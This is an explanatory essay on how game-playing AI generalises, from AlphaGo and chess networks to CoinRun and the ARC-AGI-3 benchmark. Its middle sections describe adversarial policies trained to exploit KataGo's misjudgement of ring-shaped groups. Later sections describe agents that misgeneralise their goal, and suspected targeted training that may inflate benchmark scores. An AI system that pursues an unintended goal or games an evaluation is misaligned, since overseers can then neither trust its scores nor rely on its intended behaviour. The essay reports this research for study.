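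The second half is stronger, because match results show that AlphaGo surpassed the human games. As with AlphaZero, a sceptic can reply that the finished network only generalises within the data it generated through self-play. AlphaGo could generate that data because a short program can apply the rules of Go exactly and always identify the winner correctly, whereas no one can simulate a patient or an economy so exactly.

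Both descriptions fit, because the learning method went beyond the human data by producing better data, and the network then generalised from that. Neither implies that the network can handle positions unlike those in the human games and its own games.

### Moves 37 and 78

The 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which AlphaGo won 4–1, produced a famous example for each side. The optimists' example is move 37 in the second game. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in ten thousand. Such a low probability gives a move a tiny bonus in the search. By the simplified formula, a rival move with a 40% probability would need about 4,000 visits before its bonus fell as low as move 37's. AlphaGo chose move 37 because high evaluations of the positions that followed outweighed its rarity in human play.

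The move therefore went beyond what the imitating network offered, and it is not a blend of typical human choices. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, call it an exceptionally strong, novel idea and a prominent example of knowledge that only a machine had. Still, it is a single move that people picked out afterwards from five long games.

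Sceptics cite Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which he won. AlphaGo had also given this move a probability of about one in ten thousand. Hassabis said that the value network still put AlphaGo's chances at around 70% on the next move, and that the estimate collapsed only around move 87.

The same mechanism may explain both moves. On its own turn, AlphaGo had time to discover that an unlikely move was good. When Lee played an unlikely move, AlphaGo had probably searched it little beforehand, and self-play would have produced few similar positions to learn from, because the versions playing each other rarely chose such moves. One lost game is weak evidence of a general flaw, but the later defeats of KataGo, a Go program of the same family, make the loss harder to dismiss as bad luck.

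Halina (2020), in *Creativity and AI*, judges AlphaGo by the standards psychologists use for problem solving in animals, and concludes that it lacks an important part of creativity, the ability to work across different domains. No result in Go could remove this limit.

### Chess networks that only imitate

AlphaGo combines imitation, self-play and search, so we can't tell from its wins what imitation achieves by itself. Two chess studies test imitation without self-play or search. In the one by Zhang and colleagues, described at the beginning, networks trained on the games of players rated up to 1000 or 1300 reached a rating of about 1500 by always choosing the most probable move.

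They also used the chess engine Stockfish to measure where the gain came from, comparing the model's most probable move with moves sampled in the learned proportions. Choosing the most probable move raised the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but the benefit was concentrated in a small number of positions, where it could exceed 5 points. This fits the explanation that a majority vote averages out the players' errors, since weak players tend to play reasonably for much of a game and then blunder.

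After about move 15, however, nearly every position is new, so the network has no recorded human moves to count and must pool the choices people made in similar positions. The averaging therefore depends on same-source generalisation. But Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, place this effect among three ways in which a model can outperform its sources:

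- It can average out independent errors. In one experiment, the training text came from 100 simulated experts who each had only 20% of the facts right. The model still answered over 80% of questions correctly, because the wrong answers were spread over many alternatives.
- It can follow whichever expert knows the subject. This works if experts write more about what they know than about what they do not.
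- It can combine facts from different experts to answer a question that none of them could. If one expert knows who directed a film and another knows where that director was born, the model may be able to name the birthplace of the film's director.

Only the last kind involves inputs that never occurred in training. The chess result is of the first kind. AlphaGo's gains from self-play do not fit any of the three well, because playing itself gave it results that its human sources did not contain.

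The other study used a much stronger teacher than human players. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16, a chess engine that relies on search, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. The 15.3 billion estimates took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor. The researchers then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these estimates from the position alone. To play, the transformer rates each legal move once and picks the best, without looking further ahead.

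The transformer reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, each of which required the whole sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training set, so memorised positions can explain very little of this score. In the ordinary test set, 14.7% of positions were also in the training set, mostly from openings. Ruoss and colleagues kept the overlapping positions because removing them would have changed the distribution.

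The network's results against people slightly overstate its strength. When several moves all looked completely winning, it tended to switch between plans, so Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among them. Against other programs on Lichess, its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that its occasional tactical errors do more damage against programs, and that ratings from games against people and against programs may not be comparable.

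They also held a tournament between programs, whose ratings are on a different scale from those for Go:

| Program | Learned from | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Stockfish's estimates | 2,299 | – |
| AlphaZero | Self-play | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | Self-play | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the training data | – | – | 2,711 |

The figures without search for AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same ideas, come from playing whichever move leads to the position the value network rates highest. Search added more than 400 points to each. The programs differ in size, input and training, so small gaps in the table mean little.

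The transformer is strong evidence of same-source generalisation, since it judges new positions well without any search. But it did not surpass the engine it learned from, and their ratings imply that it would win only about 9% of games against that engine. Ruoss and colleagues think this kind of training is unlikely to produce a player much better than its source. With a single engine as the source, there are far fewer individual errors to average out than with many human players.

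### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Winning alone does not show that a program has new ideas, since it may win just by calculating more. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could identify many human chess concepts in the network's internal activity, although it was not trained on human games. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that do not appear in human games.

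They represented a concept as a direction in the space of the network's activations. To find one, they compared a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it rejected. They looked for a direction that used as few units as possible and along which the preferred line scored higher at every step. They chose positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, which made simple concepts less likely.

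Most of the candidate concepts failed a test of usefulness. Schut and colleagues showed examples of each concept to an earlier version of the network and checked whether it then chose better moves in other positions with that concept. This test and the choice of a suitable earlier version removed 97.6% of the candidates. A test of novelty then removed 27.1% of the rest. It kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from human games did.

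Four leading grandmasters, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik and Gukesh Dommaraju, then tried to learn the concepts. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and solved new puzzles with the same concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study, give the share of answers that matched AlphaZero's:

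| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the percentages are based on only 12 puzzles per test for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. The gains were five, three, two and one additional correct answers. The puzzles used before and after the lesson were different and may not have been equally hard. The study also had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. One player solved a puzzle on one concept before the lesson but failed a puzzle on the same concept afterwards.

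The examples suggest that AlphaZero's novelty lies mostly in how it combines and ranks known ideas. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated to the same square. Provoking a weakness this way is an old idea, but here the pawn move weakened the king just enough to make a later queen sacrifice work, and AlphaZero made that sacrifice for long-term position instead of an immediate attack. If this counts as new, it is a new combination of familiar parts, as in the image generators, except that the result of the game can show whether the combination is good.

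### Sutton's argument about discovery

Sutton has turned this difference into a general argument. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he argued in a 2026 talk that discovery takes three steps: variation, which produces different options; evaluation, which tests them; and selective retention, which keeps the ones that work. He finds the same steps in evolution, the scientific method and reinforcement learning. A purely generative model, trained to produce outputs like its examples, has variation but no evaluation. It may produce something new and good, but it cannot distinguish this from something new and bad, so it does not retain the discovery.

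In AlphaGo, the policy network and the search supply variation, the value network and the final score supply evaluation, and training retains what worked. Move 37 shows why evaluation matters. A network that only imitated people might play it once in ten thousand similar situations, but nothing in its training would favour the move over the many bad moves that people play equally rarely.

The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026) accepts the core of Sutton's argument but objects that his own counterexamples undercut his verdict on language models. He lists AlphaGo, AlphaZero and the mathematics system AlphaProof as capable of discovery, but also Claude Code, a language model with tools for writing and running programs. The objection seems right if his verdict is about language models in general, but it is weaker against his narrower target,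 models that do not evaluate their own output while running.

That narrower version also has a problem, because AlphaGo Zero's network plays well even without search, when it evaluates only the current position and picks its most probable move. The evaluation had already happened during training, and the weights retained the results. A language model trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers could retain discoveries in the same way. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and is also on Sutton's list, fits the scheme less well, because it learned mainly from structures that laboratories had already determined.

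Zhang and colleagues' chess networks are another apparent counterexample, since they surpassed their sources without evaluating any moves. They did so by choosing the moves that were already most popular, which let them avoid common blunders but gave them no way to find a good move that hardly anyone plays. Sutton's argument is more convincing for discoveries like that. It is also easiest to apply where results can be tested easily and reliably, such as by a final score or by whether a program runs. According to The Decoder, it is still an open question how far systems of this type can go beyond games, programming and other clearly testable tasks.

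## How superhuman Go programs lose to unusual positions

AlphaGo may have lost after Lee Sedol's move 78 because the position was of a kind that self-play rarely reaches. In 2022, researchers began searching for such positions systematically by training a program solely to beat another. This tests out-of-distribution generalisation, because the attacker steers the game into kinds of positions that were very rare in the training games, while the board and rules stay the same.

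### Groups and rings

In Go, stones of one colour connected along the lines of the board form a group. The empty points next to the group are its liberties, and when the opponent fills the last of them, the whole group comes off the board. An empty point enclosed by a group is an eye. A group with two eyes is safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once, and a stone played into one would have no liberties.

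A cyclic group is a closed ring of stones around some of the opponent's stones. The opponent can capture a ring of any size in the same way as any other group, by surrounding it from outside and filling all its liberties.

### An opponent trained to beat one program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. Their attacker learned in a similar way, but it trained against fixed copies of KataGo instead of itself. It started with random weights and played early, weak versions of KataGo before stronger ones. During its tree search, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

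When KataGo played without search, the first attacker won by getting it to pass, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo so that it could not pass too early, and trained a second attacker, which discovered the cyclic attack. Training the second attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The attacker sets up a small group and lets KataGo enclose it in a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning is above 99%, and this estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture.

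The attacker won all 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, although KataGo is already superhuman with about 128. It won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million steps, which take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

Amateurs can easily beat the attacker, even though it beats KataGo, which beats the best professionals. The attacker must therefore be exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo rather than playing better Go overall.

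People can also exploit the weakness. One member of the team, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on a public server, without help from a computer. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost certainly let a human professional beat anyone.

### Average case and worst case

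For comparison, The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with an advantage of two stones. Shin doubted that he could win consistently, even with that advantage. Shin had to play well enough to keep his advantage, whereas the expert only had to reach a kind of position that the program misjudged.

A match like Shin's measures average-case generalisation, which is how well a program does across the positions that normally arise against a certain kind of opponent. Worst-case generalisation is how well it does in the positions it handles worst, out of all those an opponent can bring about. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a program misjudges a kind of position that arises in one of every 10,000 ordinary games. A 100-game match has only about a 1% chance of including such a position, but an opponent who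 can steer towards it may win nearly every game.

Self-play can leave such weaknesses in place, even though the program always faces an opponent that plays to win. Both players use the same network, so if it overestimates the safety of rings, neither player is likely to attack them. Few training games then include the capture of a ring, and the error persists. Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play do provably lead to a strategy that nobody can exploit.

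### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of removing the weakness.

The first defence was to train on known examples. In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from cyclic positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker. But after Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned that attacker against the defended program, the attacker won 92% of games. The fine-tuning needed only 8% as much computation as the defence, and the attacker's strategy changed slightly.

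They also found an attack that does not use rings. In this "gift attack", KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, apparently expecting to capture one back. But recapturing would repeat an earlier whole-board position, which the rules forbid, and the attacker uses the delay to rescue a group that had seemed lost. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, calls the gift inexplicable. Perhaps the ban on repetition so rarely affects a move's value that the network did not learn when it matters, although its input marks the moves that the ban makes illegal.

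For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an attacker in turn over nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker, and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. The final version of KataGo beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds. However, a new attacker trained afterwards won 81% of its games against that version when it used 512 search steps per move. Training the new attacker took less than 5% of the computation used to train the program it beat. The new attacker had also learned a cyclic attack.

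The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. In a convolutional network, information passes mainly between neighbouring points, whereas a transformer can relate distant points directly. Wu had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer entirely on its own self-play games, and it won two of three games against professionals. But a fine-tuned version of the original attacker beat it 78% of the time, again with a ring.

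The table shows how often the attackers won against each defence.

| Defence | Attacker | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known positions, December 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 27% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | Gift attacker | 512 | 91% |
| Known positions, May 2024 | Later cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
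| Nine rounds | New attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | New attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | Fine-tuned cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, where several members of the team worked.

The nine rounds also show that a failed attack is weak evidence that a program is safe, because the attacker's training may have got stuck. In the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds, the attackers did relatively badly against the programs they had trained to beat, but the attacker from the ninth round later beat all of those programs, even when they used a lot of search. A successful attack does prove that a weakness exists, and anyone can check it by replaying the games.

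### Whether the program learned the concept

The first two defences worked against the attacks used in training but failed against variants that differed in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the stones inside it. For people, these differences are subtle and hardly affect how difficult it is to defend. A player who understood that a ring is captured when it runs out of liberties would not need to be taught again for a longer ring. This suggests that the program learned many cases of the ring but not the general rule.

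Both of these defences included examples of the attacks in training, so the usual explanation for failure, that the training data contained none, does not apply to them. The transformer never trained on the attacks, so its failure shows only that replacing the convolutional network is not enough to remove the weakness.

The network seems to have an incomplete concept of a ring that further training can improve. Wang and colleagues compared its internal activity on a ring and on the same position with one stone changed to break the ring. The clearest differences appeared in a few channels of one layer, and training on cyclic positions had changed the activity of those channels in a similar way.

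One reply is that a search for the worst case will find a fault in almost anything. Perfect play in Go is beyond any computer, so KataGo must have weaknesses. The comparison with people is also uneven. An attacker can play thousands of games against KataGo while its weights stay fixed, whereas a professional who lost a ring of stones in one game would watch for the same attack in the next.

This explains why some weakness exists, but not why amateurs can understand and avoid this one. Other networks also have the weakness. Without further training, the attacker from the first study won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other programs that even the best humans almost never beat.

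A better objection to the claim that the programs are easy to beat is that they lose less often when they search more. Against the program from the nine rounds, the new attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the number of search steps rose from 512 to 4,096. Wang and colleagues also examined ten positions in which KataGo had made its decisive mistake with about 1,600 steps. With 50,000 steps it preferred a correct move in five of them, and with 500,000 in eight.

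But attackers can adapt to search by setting longer traps. In games won by an early version of the cyclic attacker, an average of 6.4 moves passed between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture of the ring. The average was 8.4 for a later version that had trained against much deeper search and was playing KataGo with ten million steps. Search can correct the network's error if it looks far enough ahead to find the capture, so a strong result with search does not show that the network judges rings correctly.

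The attacks do not affect these programs' average strength, which limits what can be concluded from them. They show that a program can generalise extremely well on average and still fail on a simple case of the same game, but they do not show that it merely memorised its games. Ordinary matches would probably never have revealed the failure. Go players had used KataGo for years before the attack without discovering the weakness, as far as Wang and colleagues know.

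### Explanations and the present position

Nobody knows exactly why networks misjudge rings. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo*, Wu suggests that they apply patterns that work for ordinary groups. For example, players have a rule of thumb that an eye is false, and so gives no lasting protection, if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The stones around such an eye are usually not all connected, so the opponent can capture some of them. But in a ring, they may be connected around the rest of the ring, which makes the eye real. A player who followed the rule would then think a safe ring was doomed. KataGo makes the opposite mistake in the attacks and treats a doomed ring as safe. In both cases, a judgement based on local patterns fails because the group closes on itself.

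Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness, since a program that plays only against itself may never explore such positions. But self-play cannot be the whole explanation. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested a convolutional network trained on a million human games, without self-play. The network lost about 70% of its games against the original cyclic attacker, starting from 24 openings that already contained rings. Rings are probably rare in human games too, so a shortage of examples may be the common cause.

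A second network by Ju and colleagues, which alternates convolutional and transformer layers, lost only 24% of games from the same openings. This is an improvement, but they did not train a new attacker against this network. The transformer of Tseng and colleagues lost only 2.5% of games to the original attacker with 512 search steps, but the fine-tuned attacker then beat it.

KataGo has since adopted transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports much stronger analysis and fewer mistakes in complicated fights. This is evidence about average performance and does not show how the new networks would do against an attacker trained to beat them.

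Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, but finding the attacks takes a lot of computation. In their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders. The researchers also propose training against a varied population of opponents, or updating the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it.

According to Wu, added training examples have corrected the vast majority of the cyclic positions that KataGo used to misjudge, but he calls the underlying problem "still unsolved". Rings can vary in size, liberties, eyes and the groups they are fighting, and these features combine in too many ways for anyone to supply examples of them all. People often grasp the idea after a few examples, while the network seems to need examples of nearly every combination.

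## Game players on new levels and new games

KataGo's failures all came in one game, with a board and rules that never change. Video games let researchers vary much more. A program can generate thousands of levels for one game, so researchers can test whether an agent has learned the game or only the levels it practised on. They can also give an agent a game it has never played, with rules it has to discover.

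### New levels of the same game

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple game for measuring how well agents cope with new levels. The player starts at the far left of a level and must avoid fixed and moving obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which gives the only reward. A random seed determines each level's layout, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited. At the time, researchers usually tested agents on the levels used for training, so an agent that had only memorised a route could appear skilled.

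The researchers trained agents for 256 million steps on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, then tested them on new levels from the same generator. Another group of agents got a new level in every round, about two million in all. The table shows the percentage of levels that a small convolutional network and a deeper one solved.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
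|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 2,000 | 92.7% | 75.6% | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

With 100 training levels, both networks solved almost all of those levels but only two-thirds of new ones. The deeper network needed about 4,000 training levels to close most of this gap. In a maze game, the gap persisted with larger training sets. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes scored 92 on those mazes and 68 on new ones, and the difference disappeared only with about 128,000 training mazes.

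Cobbe and colleagues then tested ways to reduce overfitting in agents trained on 500 levels. Weight decay and dropout both noticeably narrowed the gap, weight decay more so than dropout. Data augmentation, which here meant covering random rectangles of the screen with random colours, also improved results on new levels. So did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. But combining augmentation, batch normalisation and weight decay worked only slightly better than using one of them alone, which suggests that they address much the same problem.

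Randomness during play helped more than any of these controls. In one version, the computer sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one. This presumably makes a memorised sequence of moves less useful, because one random jump can leave the agent in a place where the remaining moves no longer work.

All these results concern same-source generalisation, since one generator made both the training and the test levels. They show that a few hundred training levels are too few and several thousand can be enough, but they provide no test of what an agent would do on a level the generator never makes, such as one with the coin in the middle.

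### Skilful play towards the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on ordinary CoinRun, where the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place that the player could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

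Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but behaves as if it were pursuing a different reward. They distinguish this from a capability failure, where the agent dies or gets stuck. A single score would not separate the two, because an agent that falls into a pit and one that runs past the coin both earn nothing.

Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same reward on every training level. The training data therefore could not determine which goal an agent learned, just as readings between −π and π could not distinguish the sine from its Taylor polynomial. Running right was apparently easier to learn. More levels of the same kind would not have helped, because both goals would have earned the same reward on those too.

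The success rate can hide this failure, because a player running to the right will collect many coins on the way. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper with the same name as the game, reports that a standard trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. According to the paper, the small difference could plausibly have come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck.

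Varying the coin's position during training does help. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it much more reliably. This adds levels like the test levels to the training source, so the problem becomes one of same-source generalisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a stronger result from a replication, in which agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level, including positions where no training coin had been. This is out-of-distribution generalisation, and it required only enough variation to break the link between the coin and the end of the level.

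How much variation is enough depends on the game. CoinRun later became part of Procgen, a suite of games with generated levels. Langosco and colleagues also modified Procgen's maze game, in which a mouse looks for cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse later ran to that corner even if the cheese was elsewhere. When the cheese was placed at random in a region around the corner during training, the mouse still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

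In another maze experiment, an agent trained on mazes where the reward was a yellow diagonal line, then entered mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training made colour more important than shape, so the choice reflects the network's inductive bias. Whether the choice counts as a failure depends on whether the experimenter wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things.

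In a game with keys and chests, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each opening used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless. The agent had learned to pursue keys as a goal, though they had only been useful for opening chests.

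### ARC-AGI-3

The agents in these experiments played one game each. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests a single model on many unfamiliar games. François Chollet, who drew the distinction between local and extreme generalisation, co-founded the foundation.

The foundation describes the design of the games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game appears on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and waits for the player to act. The player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but each game allows only some of these actions. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes mean or how to win. The prompt tells a model only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to enter its moves.

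The designers left out words, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to avoid similarities with existing games. A player needs only basic expectations, such as that objects persist and bounce off one another. Of the 135 games, the foundation published 25 and keeps 110 hidden, half for testing companies' models and half for its prize competition. The hidden games are harder, and the designers deliberately limited the overlap between their mechanics and those of the published games.

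Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that humans can solve all the games therefore does not mean that a typical person can solve them all.

The score rewards learning a game in few actions. For each level that a model finishes, it is

(human actions / machine actions)²

The score for a level is the square of the ratio of human to machine actions. If the human figure is 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The human figure is roughly the median among testers who finished the level on their first attempt. The ratio is capped at 1.15 so that one lucky shortcut doesn't distort the average. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, an agent that finishes only the first can score at most 1/15, or 6.7%.

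To save money, official tests stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The machine in the example would have to stop at 50 actions and score 0% instead of 1%. A low score can therefore mean that a model was making slow progress or none.

Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the best official score at the launch, 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that two later models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, also scored below 1%, and that the foundation found three recurring kinds of error in 160 of their runs. Early models sometimes mistook a new game for a familiar one, which is especially harmful here because a player who assumes the wrong rules wastes actions on the wrong goal. The forecasting model TimesFM made a similar mistake when it continued the polynomial as a sine.

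### From under 1% to 100%

Scores then rose quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the record with 7.8%, until Anthropic's Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another that preserved its reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026) reports the results the foundation published in December in *ARC Prize 2026*.

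| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

These scores are for hidden games. A score near 100% means that the model finished almost every level about as efficiently as a capable person playing for the first time, although very efficient play on some levels can make up for slightly inefficient play on others. ARC Prize also reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels.

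The models' written reasoning suggests that they did this by representing games in symbols. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra built a compact model of each game, with the mechanics written as logical rules and its own shorthand for tracking the situation and planning moves. Opus 5 had already translated some games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections.

A model's written reasoning is not always a reliable guide to how it reached its answer, as the experiments with letter strings showed. In these games, however, the low action counts support ARC Prize's view that the model's rules described the games accurately, though they do not show where the rules came from. A model that acted on a wrong rule would get unexpected results and need extra actions to correct its mistake.

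### The dispute over the harness

A harness is the software around a model in a test, and it controls, among other things, what the model can remember between steps. The standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that this setup made the company's model look much worse than it was.

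The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model still had access to its past moves and short notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once the total exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record holds at most 42 pictures. In a long game, the model would lose access to the early moves from which it had learned the rules.

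OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its private reasoning and, when the record grew too long, continued from a summary of it. The model's score on the 25 published games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on those games. Opus 5's score of 30.2% comes from the harder hidden games, so it isn't safe to compare it with the 38.3%, although news coverage did.

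Chollet largely accepted the argument. He considered general settings acceptable if any customer can use them and nobody developed them for this test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less even, but thought this was tolerable if the settings and costs are clear.

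The results for GPT-6 Astra support OpenAI's explanation. With the standard harness, more reasoning before each move raised the score from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the harness that preserves reasoning, the score barely changed, from 98.4% to 98.6%. This suggests that with the standard harness, the model spent much of the extra effort recovering what it had already worked out.

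A harness can also contain a solution to the game, which is a much more serious problem. *ARC-AGI-3* describes an experiment in which researchers built harnesses around three published games and then tried them on the rest. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with Duke University's. In another game, it scored 0% with or without it. The foundation concludes that performance with such a harness does not carry over from known games to unknown ones. However, neither game is among the three that the paper names as the researchers' examples, so the harness may have helped in one new game but not in another.

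ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several custom harnesses that reached 99% to 100% on the published games by July 2026. One makes the model write a Python program that simulates the game, check it and plan with it. Another does not act on a suspected rule until the rule explains everything that has already happened. These methods may be good, but their scores are weak evidence of how they would do on new games, because a harness released by ARC Prize also gets 100% on the published games by replaying human moves.

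The harness that preserves reasoning keeps the model's own work on the game and adds no rules, strategies or simulator. Its score is therefore better evidence of whether a trained system can learn a new game, since people also remember what they were thinking one move ago. The standard score is better for comparing companies under equal conditions, but it partly measures how well a model plays after losing its earlier reasoning.

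### Possible training on similar puzzles

A better harness cannot explain the rise within the standard column, which the doubters suspect came from targeted training. Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, according to *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* in The Decoder. Anthropic has not explained the improvement. ARC Prize attributes it to stronger logical reasoning, but The Decoder considers it plausible that the company trained the model on similar puzzles, which would not require access to the hidden games, and rewarded it for exploring, finding rules and correcting mistakes.

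Something like this seems to have happened with the two earlier ARC tests, which use still pictures. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could have a model invent and solve millions of such puzzles, then check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The test puzzles would then closely resemble some of the training puzzles, even if none were identical.

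As evidence, the foundation quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used the correct names for colours that the prompt gave only as numbers. The prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colour code, so the code must have been in the model's training data. This does not show how much similar material the data contained or how much that material helped.

The most direct evidence about Opus 5 comes from Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5. On ARC-AGI-3, it had been well ahead of Anthropic's Fable-class models, which scored around 20%. Its improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was also far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. If the ARC-AGI-3 gain had come entirely from better general reasoning, one would expect a larger gain on another set of puzzle games.

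In one Witness puzzle with common game mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, so it could not have discovered them by exploring. In another puzzle, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on genre-specific data, but Witness cannot identify what data Anthropic used. Two puzzles are also a small sample, and Opus 5's results in July do not show how GPT-6 Astra or later models would do.

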